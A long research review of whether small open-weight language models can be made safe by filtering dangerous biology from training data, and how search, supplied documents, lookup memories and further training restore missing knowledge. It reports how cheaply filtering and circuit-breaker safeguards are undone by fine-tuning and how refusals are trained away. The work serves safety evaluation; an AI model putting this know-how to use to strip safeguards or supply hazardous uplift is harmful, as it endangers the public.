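Filtering works better against some kinds of misuse than others. When other teams filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. After comparing those results with their own, the researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusively or complying with harmful requests. Fraud requires few rare facts, so filtering would probably do little to prevent it.

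The researchers also tried mixing documents full of invented biology into the final stage of training, hoping to make the missing facts even harder to learn. This didn't reliably help, and on several tests the models scored higher than models whose training data had only been filtered. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about how biology questions work to guess better.

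### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so removing a subject only helps if it is hard to put back. The researchers trained their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the scientific papers that accompany WMDP. According to EleutherAI's summary, every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores at all.

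Circuit breaking, a safeguard that the team had added to a finished model, did far worse. It disrupts a model's internal activity when the model deals with the forbidden subject. It lost its effect after a little training on biology papers, and even after training on the Wikipedia text.

The filtered models recovered slowly, as the research on storage would lead one to expect. The 305 million tokens were only two passes through the papers, whereas Lu and colleagues' models could hardly recall any set of facts accurately after fewer than about 35 passes. The result therefore shows that a short course of training doesn't restore a missing subject, but longer training might. The researchers who built the filtered models say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. They call the models tamper-resistant but do not claim that they could withstand an unlimited quantity of good data.

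They expect data to be the main obstacle for someone with few resources. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. Computing is much cheaper. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the further-training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The estimate for reversing the filter seems too low, because the filtered models had not caught up when those runs ended. Even if reversing it fully cost a hundred times as much, computing would still be cheaper than creating a dataset like WMDP's.

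Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering caused the slow recovery. In their re-test, the filtered model's disadvantage could disappear or reverse, even though both models gave the same answers at release as before. Their runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so the results cast more doubt on filtering as the explanation than on how a filtered model would perform over 10,000 steps.

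Other studies report very different amounts of further training needed to catch up on a missing subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strictly filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after 92 million tokens on the subject. A model that had learned the subject and then undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove it, caught up after 13 million.

Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026) reports an even smaller figure after removing the most medical fifth of the training text for models of up to 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, which is the length of about eight papers.

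The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Both *Beyond Data Filtering* and Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted text on the missing subject as well as the unfiltered model did. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. Eight papers can't replace the roughly 4 billion tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed, so their model probably learned mostly how medical articles are written. The 0.1B medical model halved its perplexity but barely beat guessing on an exam, which shows that a model can get much better at predicting text on a subject and still answer questions about it poorly. Question scores are the better guide to risk because someone who wants to use a model's knowledge needs correct answers.

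Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger method. At intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The 1B model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 170 papers. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in a model with 113 million parameters. General ability fell only slightly, although the model also got somewhat worse at biology. They also measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers to medical questions. By that measure, the 1B model trained this way was still worse than the filtered one after the longest further training they tried, but by then it did about as well as a model trained on text with only the medical words removed.

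Maiwald and colleagues found much less lasting protection in models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed all viral proteins from the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral protein sequences but left other proteins almost unaffected. Further training on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost ability, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the 3B model. Predicting sequences is much closer to the useful skill in a protein model than in a language model, so a quick recovery matters more here. The data was also easy to get from a public database.

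### Filtering larger models

Filtering has a greater effect on larger models, at least over the range of sizes tested so far. Rathi and Radford used two methods to filter medical content from the training data of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One discarded whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*. The other removed only the medical words and phrases, so the model could still learn from the rest of a farming page that mentioned a disease in passing.

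On medical text, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical words did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computation. These ratios are based on how well the models predicted text, so they don't mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times fewer facts. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one told a user that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse in biology but no worse in unrelated subjects.

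Filtering reduces larger models' knowledge of the subject more, because unfiltered models learn more about it as model size increases and filtered models don't keep up. Maiwald and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. No language model in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so it remains uncertain whether the trend continues into the hundreds of billions.

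Some knowledge is also likely to get past a filter. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from sentences quoted on English pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English text. In their own tests, a poor classifier could still filter effectively if they set it to remove more text and trained for longer, though this also discards more harmless material.

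Developers have commercial reasons not to discard much text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) studied filters that developers use to improve quality, not safety. They found that large enough models could learn useful things even from very noisy text, and suggest that such filters may lose their advantage as computing budgets grow. If so, a developer might see a safety filter as a waste of useful data, even though the general test scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a narrow filter does little harm to a model's general ability.

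Developers of published models filter their training data to different degrees, and outsiders often can't check how much. OpenAI says it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but EleutherAI's researchers note that developers who make such statements don't disclose how much they removed or what effect it had. Reflection AI removed unnecessary personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text. It says it will add detection tailored to individual harms in future filtering, so Beam's score on rare biology questions probably reflects whatever its web text contained.

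A model trained on filtered data can still learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions while answering others. The version with medical words removed from its training data refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The version with whole medical documents removed had trouble telling medical questions from other questions.

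### What filtered models did with the right text

*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether a model that had never learned a subject could use information about it. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question from each, aiming for questions that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. Each model took the test twice, once closed-book and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

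On the closed-book test, the filtered models did little better than guessing. When given the abstract, they scored only slightly below the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that the best performance may require both stored knowledge and supplied text.

Filtering therefore limits what a model can recall much more than what it can do with information it is given. The filtered model lacked particular facts, but it learned to read technical passages from the other 90% or so of its training text. A small model that lacks knowledge of a subject because of its size could probably use supplied text in the same way, if it reads well enough.

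Combining filtering with circuit breaking kept models from answering well even when given the abstract. But none of the models, including those with both safeguards, withstood further training followed by an open-book test.

The open-book test was easy in two ways. Every prompt contained the right abstract, so a model never had to search for it or choose between sources that disagreed. A non-expert could also answer each question by reading one paragraph, so the test didn't measure whether a model could combine many documents into a plan or work out why an experiment had failed. A person with the abstract wouldn't have needed a model to answer the question. Because people can use search tools directly, the researchers similarly expect a model that depends on those tools to provide limited uplift.

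## Does access to search make up for what a small model does not know?

Outside an open-book test, a model has to find the right page among many that look relevant and then decide whether to believe it. How far search can replace stored knowledge depends on how much a model has to know to search well.

### From a question to an answer

A search agent is a language model connected to software that runs searches and opens web pages. The model writes a query, receives a list of results, opens some of them, and then either searches again or answers. What it reads goes into its context window, which limits how much it can consider at once. The ten thousand volcanology papers in the earlier example come to about 125 million tokens, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds only about ten of them. If the model searches badly, it fills the window with papers that don't help it answer the question.

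Writing a search query takes some knowledge of a field's vocabulary. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on questions such as which material a named restorer used to replace the missing left hand of a famous statue. The model can copy its search terms from a question like that. But a question that only describes a steady, rhythmic signal on a seismograph doesn't include the volcanologists' term for it, "harmonic tremor". A model that doesn't know the term can often find it on an introductory page with a few more searches. Complications that the question doesn't mention are a bigger problem. Calculating how much gas a volcano gives off requires the wind speed at the height of the plume, and a model that doesn't know this has no reason to look up the wind speed.

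Separate software ranks the results, so the model does little at this step. Older systems score pages by the words they share with the query, and newer ones compare meanings by turning the query and each page into a list of numbers. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, used to train a 4B search model. The software picked the 15 closest documents, a second program sorted them again, and the model chose which to open from 150-character previews of the best ten.

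Understanding a retrieved page mostly takes general reading ability, although technical text is easier for a model that already knows the terms. Stored knowledge matters more when sources disagree. Qu and colleagues list checking a claim across independent sources as one of five basic search skills, and give the example of whether a certain milk powder contains sucrose. A model can compare several pages by reasoning alone, but if five pages copied the same mistake, they will seem to confirm it. A specialist may notice that the value is impossible.

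The model also has to stop searching at the right point. Dao and Vu found that their model read until it came across something familiar and then answered too early. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a much larger model, which did worse than some rivals on open-ended research questions because it tended to rely on what it already knew and did not search far enough. Partial knowledge of a subject can therefore make a model search less.

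### Small models that ignore the page in front of them

The evidence on whether small models can use what they find is mixed. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, none trained specifically for search. The main experiment used four of the models and 756 general-knowledge questions. Each model answered first without help, which separated the questions it knew from those it didn't, and then again with a passage that contained the answer.

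Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B knew 18.5% of the answers. With the passage, it correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously missed. It also got 41.6% of the questions it had known wrong. The net change in its overall score was therefore

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ 4.2 points

With passages from an ordinary search, there was a net loss of about 3 points. When the 7B model failed despite having the right passage, it wrote something unrelated to the text in 61% of cases and declined to answer in another 24%.

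These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. An answer counted only if it matched the expected wording, and accepting longer or partial answers would raise 14.6% to about 21%. The choice of passages may be a bigger problem. Pandey selected passages that contained the words of the answer, from a library holding about 2% of English Wikipedia. A passage can mention "London" or "1997" without being relevant to the question, and a model would be right to ignore it. Leaving out the 15% of passages that seemed least relevant hardly changed the results, which suggests that irrelevant passages don't fully explain them. The four models were also a generation older than the best small models of 2025, and Pandey ran them with parameters rounded to 4 bits.

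The filtered 6.9B models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were also not trained for search, made good use of the abstracts they were given, but they only had to choose among four options. Small models seem able to extract facts from a page in favourable conditions, but not reliably.

### What training for search adds

Dao and Vu of Menlo Research built Jan-nano from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which they trained by trial and error on 10,325 questions. Each question required the model to link two to four facts. Early in training, the model earned rewards for using the search tools properly as well as for correct answers. Later, the rewards depended almost entirely on the answer.

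They then connected the model to a real web search and tested it on SimpleQA. A version with a longer context window scored 83.2%. The original Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% with the same tools, so training for search added 24 points. DeepSeek's 671B model scored 78.2% with search. Using only stored knowledge, the leading commercial models in the comparison scored between 42.6% (OpenAI's o1) and 62.5% (GPT-4.5).

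A 4B model without search would probably score far lower than any of these. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, got only 20.6% on the corrected version of SimpleQA without search or step-by-step reasoning. If Qwen3-4B would do no better without search, search added at least 39 points, more than the later training did. *Lucy* (2025) reports that an even smaller model, trained on the same questions, matched DeepSeek's 78.2%.

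SimpleQA is a favourable test for search because most of its questions ask for one fact stated on some web page. Li's questions about founding years are of the same kind. For such facts, search removes most of the disadvantage that small models have in closed-book tests.

Dao and Vu also found that a larger model can search worse. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, an 8B model scored 62.2% on a tenth of the questions, while a 4B model scored 71.0%. The larger model tended to add date filters that removed the relevant pages from its search results, and then it made up an answer. This comparison covered only two models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size in general. Jan-nano, for its part, sometimes found the right document but misread it, probably because of its size, Dao and Vu think.

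### Harder browsing tests

BrowseComp, another OpenAI test, asks for short answers that depend on several hard-to-find pieces of evidence. *DeepDive* (2025) reports that most open models scored below 10% on the test in September 2025, while the 32B model described in the paper reached 15.3%.

Qu and colleagues trained their 4B model in a copy of part of the web, which they built by downloading about 32 million pages related to the training questions. They generated the questions from Wikipedia and news articles, then deleted the article each question came from, so the model had to find the answer elsewhere. Before each stage of training, the model tried every question eight times, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly one to seven times.

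The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on three tests. Every model used search tools. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, and Xbench-DeepSearch contains search questions. The figures for the model without search training come from *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), and the rest come from Qu and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | GAIA | Xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp |
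|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, not trained for search | 4B | 28.3 | 34.0 | 1.6 |
| LiteResearcher-4B | 4B | 71.3 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (Alibaba) | 30B | 70.9 | 75.0 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 63.5 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 71.2 | 66.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 76.4 | 77.8 | 54.9 |

On the two easier tests, the trained 4B model does about as well as the others or better. On BrowseComp it beats Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its score is half of GPT-5's and about 40% of DeepSeek V3.2's. For that test it answered a random sample of 400 questions and had a smaller context window than most of the other models.

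Small differences in this table mean little, because the scores come from different tests and set-ups. *RE-TRAC* (2026), for example, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 24.1% on BrowseComp instead of 19.6%. It also reports 30.0% for its own 4B model, which learned by imitating 104,000 recorded searches by a much larger model.

The gap on BrowseComp has since narrowed. A 4B model described in *Glasseek* (2026) scored 49.0%, ahead of a 27B search model at 46.0%. In little more than a year, the best reported score for a model of this size has risen well above what open models eight times larger scored in September 2025. Training for search works so well because a computer can check short answers, as it can check solutions to contest problems. Small models have therefore improved at search much as they did at mathematics, while their recall of facts has hardly changed.

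Web pages and search engines change over time, which makes scores hard to compare, so BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. On this benchmark, an older 7B model in *CAFE* (2026) scored 4.4%, and 7.7% after training for search. *Octopus* (2026) reports 49.6% for a 4B system that divides a search among several agents, each with its own context window of about 32,000 tokens. According to its developers, it beats many far larger models. The quality of the starting model and the training method matter more than a few billion parameters.

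Large models benefit from better search methods too. *Seer* (2026) describes an add-on that scores many possible next steps and carries out only the most promising one. The add-on was designed for small agents, but it also raised a 397B model's score from 34.5% to 42.5% on 200 BrowseComp questions. Small models may therefore keep improving without closing the gap with large ones.

Every question in these tests has a short answer that somebody already knows. The tests measure how well a model finds information, and are much weaker evidence of what it could do with that information.

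### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The best-known test of search on hazardous subjects is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published with the models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company tried, before the release, to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an expert team with a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

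The biology version beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on three other sets of questions. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results of SecureBio's separate tests were somewhat less reassuring. In them, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

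The trained model's lead over other open models was small. It matched Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on the tacit-knowledge test and was slightly ahead of R1-0528 on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. It clearly beat all the other open models only on a new set of troubleshooting questions, and the original gpt-oss did too. The researchers didn't give the other models the same training or tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

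The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the combined effect of ending the model's refusals and letting it use the browser. The contribution of each must vary by test. The original model scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused them, so any gain there required it to stop refusing. It rarely refused the other questions, so browsing probably contributed much more on those. OpenAI's earlier work had also found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests.

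The tests may understate the value of browsing because the researchers, to prevent cheating, blocked some websites that could contain the answers. A real user could visit those websites, although the solution to their own failed experiment might not be on any website.

Missing training data seems to have mattered less than one might expect. OpenAI cut the text from several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. It made no such cut for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once the researchers had trained both not to refuse. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers did, and would have left some facts common enough to learn.

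Browsing added almost nothing in cybersecurity. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The researchers had blocked pages that gave away solutions and most pages that mentioned a challenge by name, which may have removed some helpful pages. But the model's typical failures had little to do with missing information. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early.

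OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk because other open models were already nearly as capable. That judgement applies to August 2025, and developers have since released GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Beam, among others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims that its model outperforms all other open models, including Kimi K3, on cybersecurity tasks but still trails the best closed ones. The gpt-oss researchers themselves warn that each such release raises the baseline against which the next developer measures added risk, so a series of small additions could become a large one.

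The 20B version of gpt-oss would count as small, but the researchers concentrated on the more capable 120B model. Their results don't show whether a 4B model would gain as much from a browser. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach "High".

### A library on the user's own disk

Retrieval can work offline. A 1-terabyte disk can hold the plain text of about 20 million papers of 50,000 characters each, while a 3B model at 2 bits per parameter stores 0.75 gigabytes. Plain text uses about eight bits for each bit of information it contains, but even after correcting for this, the disk holds roughly 170 times as much information as the model.

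Searching such a library is fast. Qu and colleagues made one index entry per page, while most systems make one per short passage, so their index was about ten times smaller. A search of their 32 million pages took about 0.15 seconds, a tenth of the time an online search engine needed. Answering 73.2 million requests during training required a research group's servers, but a single user would make far fewer requests.

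A model needs repeated training passes to learn new facts, whereas a retrieval system needs only one copy of each document. Adding or correcting a fact in the retrieval system means changing a file.

The contents of a search collection matter more than its size. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, gave small models text from two collections. The table shows a 1.4B model's average score on tests that require specific knowledge. The last row is for a bank of extra parameters trained to hold rare facts.

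| What the 1.4B model could draw on | Size | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own parameters only | – | 46.9 |
| The web text used for training | 70 terabytes | 46.1 |
| English Wikipedia | 21 gigabytes | 49.2 |
| A trained bank of extra parameters | 42 gigabytes | 52.4 |

Retrieving from the collection of web text made the model slightly worse, while retrieving from Wikipedia, which is more than 3,000 times smaller, improved it. The models had no special training in using retrieved text, so the test understates what retrieval can do. But it does show that somebody has to choose the documents well, which for a specialist subject takes some of the expertise that the documents are meant to replace.

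A small library can also lack the answer. Pandey prepared another 500 questions about obscure subjects, and no search method found a passage answering any of them, because the library covered so little of Wikipedia.

### Facts in a separate lookup memory

Another approach keeps facts in parameters but separates them from the part of the model that reasons. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a precedent, kNN-LM, which attaches a large store of text fragments to a trained model, each fragment paired with what came next. This substantially improves the prediction of rare tokens.

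*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version called Engram, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. An ordinary model uses several layers to work out that the tokens in "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one person, while Engram looks such phrases up in a very large table. At each position in the text, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into addresses in the table. The model reads the entries at those addresses, and a small gate controls how much of them it uses, depending on the context. Because the formula depends only on the text, the computer can fetch the entries in advance.

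In a comparison of two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, the one with 5.7 billion of them in a lookup table scored 60.4% on MMLU, against 57.4% for the other, and 50.7% against 48.8% on the trivia test TriviaQA. Its lead was at least as large on some reasoning tests, perhaps because the table left the early layers free for other work.

With the table switched off, the finished model kept only 29% to 44% of its score on factual tests but 81% to 93% of its score on reading comprehension. This is an artificial test, since the model had never worked without the table in training, but the large difference suggests that most of the facts were in the table and most of the reading ability was elsewhere. Such a model could lose most of its facts and still be good at reading whatever a search engine found.

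Lookup tables don't escape the limits on storage, because their entries are parameters too. Enlarging the table from 5.7 billion to 18.5 billion parameters added only about one point on TriviaQA, though Cheng and colleagues think they hadn't trained the larger model for long enough. The design's benefit is speed. When they attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a 4B and an 8B model and kept it in the computer's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, the models ran less than 3% slower. This tested only speed, and at 16 bits per parameter the table would take up 200 gigabytes, more memory than most home computers have. Still, a developer could publish a model that, like a mixture-of-experts model, stores many more facts than its speed would suggest.

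Pouransari and colleagues at Apple organised their model's memory by topic. Software sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the division twice more. Each group had its own block of parameters, which changed only when the model trained on that group's documents, so unrelated text couldn't overwrite it. To answer a question, the system finds the closest groups and loads their blocks.

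A 160M model that loaded 18 million extra parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion scored 40.3% on the specific-knowledge tests, up from 34.1%. An ordinary 410M model scored 40.9%. The gain was greatest for rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements mentioned least in web text, a 1.4B model was right 17% of the time without a memory bank and 83% with one.

This kind of memory bank could make a model either safer or more dangerous. When the researchers blocked the most relevant sixteenth of the bank, the 410M model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. A developer might therefore publish a model without the parts of the bank that cover a dangerous subject. But the researchers also attached new banks to finished open models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, without changing the original parameters. Others could do the same, although each of these banks took 1.1 trillion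 tokens of training text, more than eight times the amount Me-LLaMA's developers used for medicine.

Extra facts don't help with every problem. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, proposes basing the use of a lookup memory on what the rest of the model already knows.

### Could a person run the same search?

*Deep Ignorance* predicts that a model that depends on search tools will provide limited uplift, because people can use those tools themselves. On this view, search may fill the gaps in a small model's knowledge without making the model dangerous.

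The usual reply is that the pages are easy to access, and that the scarce skill is choosing among them, combining them and applying them to a particular problem. Esvelt's group made this argument about models and public information. The novice study by Zhang and colleagues gives it some support, because novices with models did much better than those with only the internet.

That study used large models, so it can't show what a small model with a search engine would have added. It also gives a reason to doubt that synthesis is the scarce part, because the models did not help on the exercise where every participant already had the key paper.

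"Running the same search" also assumes that people search equally well, but the browsing tests suggest that search skill varies widely. With search tools, a 4B model scored 1.6% on BrowseComp before training, while models of the same size scored between 25% and 49% after training, with much the same access to information. A novice who doesn't know what to look for might likewise get much less from a search engine than a trained model does. So a small model could provide uplift by searching better than its user, even if it added no knowledge of its own.

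The point made in *Deep Ignorance* still applies to patient people. Someone with weeks to spend can read introductions, learn the vocabulary and follow references, so a search agent mainly saves them time. That matters less to a determined attacker than to someone who would otherwise have given up. A user who knows nothing of the field will also struggle to notice when the model has relied on a bad source.

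No published trial seems to have compared novices using a small search-trained model with people using only a search engine. Existing evidence suggests that small models are good at finding information, but their ability to synthesise it is largely untested. The argument that search makes up for missing knowledge is therefore more convincing for single facts, which a person can look up in a minute, than for projects that need hundreds of them.

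### What search can't supply

Search can't find knowledge that isn't published. For its troubleshooting test, OpenAI asked biologists with PhDs to write down 52 protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that weren't available online. Answering some questions in its tacit-knowledge test might require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. The trained gpt-oss did well on the tacit-knowledge test but remained below the expert standard at finding errors in protocols. A model can sometimes infer an unpublished detail from related work, but it can't confirm the guess by searching.

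Other pages exist, but the model can't open them because journals charge for access and many websites block automated readers. Dao and Vu think their model could have scored above 85% on SimpleQA, instead of 83.2%, with a better tool for opening pages. That loss is small on questions about well-known facts, but it would probably be larger in specialist science, where the details are more likely to be in papers that only subscribers can read. This is a particular problem for a small model, because a larger one may have learned from text that quoted or summarised the paper.

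Finding instructions does not give a person the skill to follow them. Everyone in the Active Site trial could search the internet, and about 95% still failed to complete the core sequence.

A downloaded model working from its own parameters sends nothing to anyone, but a model using live search sends its queries to a company, which can log them, refuse them or notice a pattern. Jan-nano's searches in testing, for example, went through a commercial service. Live search therefore restores a little of the oversight that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. This oversight is weak, because students and researchers ask most of the same questions as people who intend harm, and a single query rarely reveals a purpose. It is also absent when the model searches a library already stored on disk.

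## How should a small model be tested before its weights are released?

A low score on a closed-book test of a dangerous subject is not enough to justify releasing a small model's weights. The test measures the model's stored knowledge, and users can fill gaps in that knowledge later by supplying documents or connecting a search engine. The model already has the reasoning ability to use these sources.

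The gap between OpenAI's two open models depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that, without a browser, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly and gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8%. On the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, they scored 91.7% and 92.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger model led by 4 points without tools, but by only 1.7 points when both models could use them.

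Tools did not always eliminate the larger model's lead. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, they reduced it only from 8.6 points to 6.7. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, the 20B model scored 42.5% and the 120B model 57.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model with a browser is as capable as a large one, or as limited as its closed-book score suggests.

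### Four ways to test the same model

A more informative evaluation would test the same model on the same questions under four conditions. In each, the developer should use a version trained not to refuse, so that refusals don't hide the model's stored knowledge.

| Condition | What the model can use | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Its parameters alone | A small model holds few facts |
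| Open-book | Relevant text in the prompt | Reasoning needs few parameters |
| Search | A search engine and other tools | Nobody can cheaply supply the facts by retrieval |
| Further training | Parameters changed by training in the field | Nobody can cheaply supply the facts by training |

The closed-book test is still worth running, because a high score would show that the model already holds the facts. The questions need to suit the model's level. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer very informative about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Older tests may still be useful for a 3B model that fails the tasks larger models have mastered.

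The open-book test should include several documents, some irrelevant or contradictory, unlike the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The search test has to allow software as well as web pages, since Lee, Worland and colleagues (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026) found that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialist biological software. They think this could lower the expertise needed to use such tools.

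When a developer tests a model by training it further, the result depends on how much money, data and skill the developer assumes an attacker has. OpenAI assumed a well-funded expert team, but small models cost much less to train, so people with smaller budgets could give them the same amount of further training. A developer could report scores at several budgets to show whether the model was still improving when training stopped.

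This test also matters because a safety evaluation covers only the version the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model can pass and then be modified into versions that would have failed, which nobody checks before use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can publish a modified model for everyone else. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for a common label for models with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 results.

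People can also combine the methods, as *Deep Ignorance* did, so the developer should repeat the open-book and search tests after further training.

None of the four conditions tests the premise that a shortage of facts limits misuse. Testing it requires a trial that compares novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a 4B model and tests it on volcanology, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The test has 200 four-option questions, and the pass mark is 60%. The developer also gives the test to a 300B model for comparison. The numbers in this example are invented.

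| Condition | 4B model (%) | 300B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 29 | 70 |
| Open-book | 78 | 88 |
| Search | 64 | 85 |
| Closed-book, after further training | 45 | 80 |

The 4B model scored 29% on the closed-book test, which is no evidence that it has any stored knowledge of volcanology. Guessing would score 25% on average, and with 200 questions a guesser's score can easily be six points higher or lower. A developer who published only this result could fairly say the model lacks knowledge of the subject.

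The model passes when the relevant papers are in its prompt, and its gap to the 300B model shrinks from 41 points to 10, so it can use facts that it could not recall. It also passes with search, so it can find most of the papers without help. Further training on volcanology papers raises its closed-book score to 45%, which is still a fail, although longer training might raise it further.

Passing the open-book test doesn't show that the model would help anyone. If volunteers with no background in volcanology scored 76% with the same papers and no model, they would gain little from the model. If they scored 40% with the papers alone and 70% with the model as well, it would provide considerable uplift. The developer needs to measure the volunteers' scores with and without the model, because the model's own score is the same in either case.

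### What developers report

OpenAI makes the most detailed case for releasing a model in the small range, but it ran its tests of dangerous capabilities, including those with a browser and after further training, on gpt-oss-120b. It reports no separate results from such tests for gpt-oss-20b, the one that can run on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Its biology evaluation did not separate stored knowledge from supplied text. Some troubleshooting questions were close to an open-book test because they described a laboratory procedure and its failed result, and then asked how to correct the procedure. The model still had to know or find out why the procedure had failed.

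OpenAI bases its case for release on the 120B model staying below the "High" threshold and on what other open models could already do. It doesn't argue that the models are safe because they are small or know little. It mentions that smaller models have less knowledge of the world only to explain why they invent more facts.

The case for releasing the 20B model seems to be that it is weaker than a larger model that passed testing. That argument is reasonable when the two models share a design and similar training, but it wouldn't help a developer that releases a 3B model with no larger version to test.

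It is also hard to say how capable a model must be to be dangerous. On questions about tacit knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of o3, OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less sure than OpenAI that o3 was below "High". In 2025 he estimated perhaps a 35% chance that thorough testing would show that o3 could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

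Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's further-training method and made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11 of them. One result was the test built on unpublished laboratory protocols. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, assessed only whether the method could show if further training would bring the model to "High", not the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Other developers provide less information. Microsoft's Phi-3 report did not present the model's poor factual recall as a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Google's Gemma models, including the 27B version of Gemma 3, as "non-frontier" releases with no safeguards designed to survive further training. This is the institute's description, not Google's own account of the risk.

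*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was evaluated with all four practices the paper recommends, and most were evaluated with none. These practices differ from the four conditions above, but developers who follow none of the practices are unlikely to have tested a small model thoroughly.

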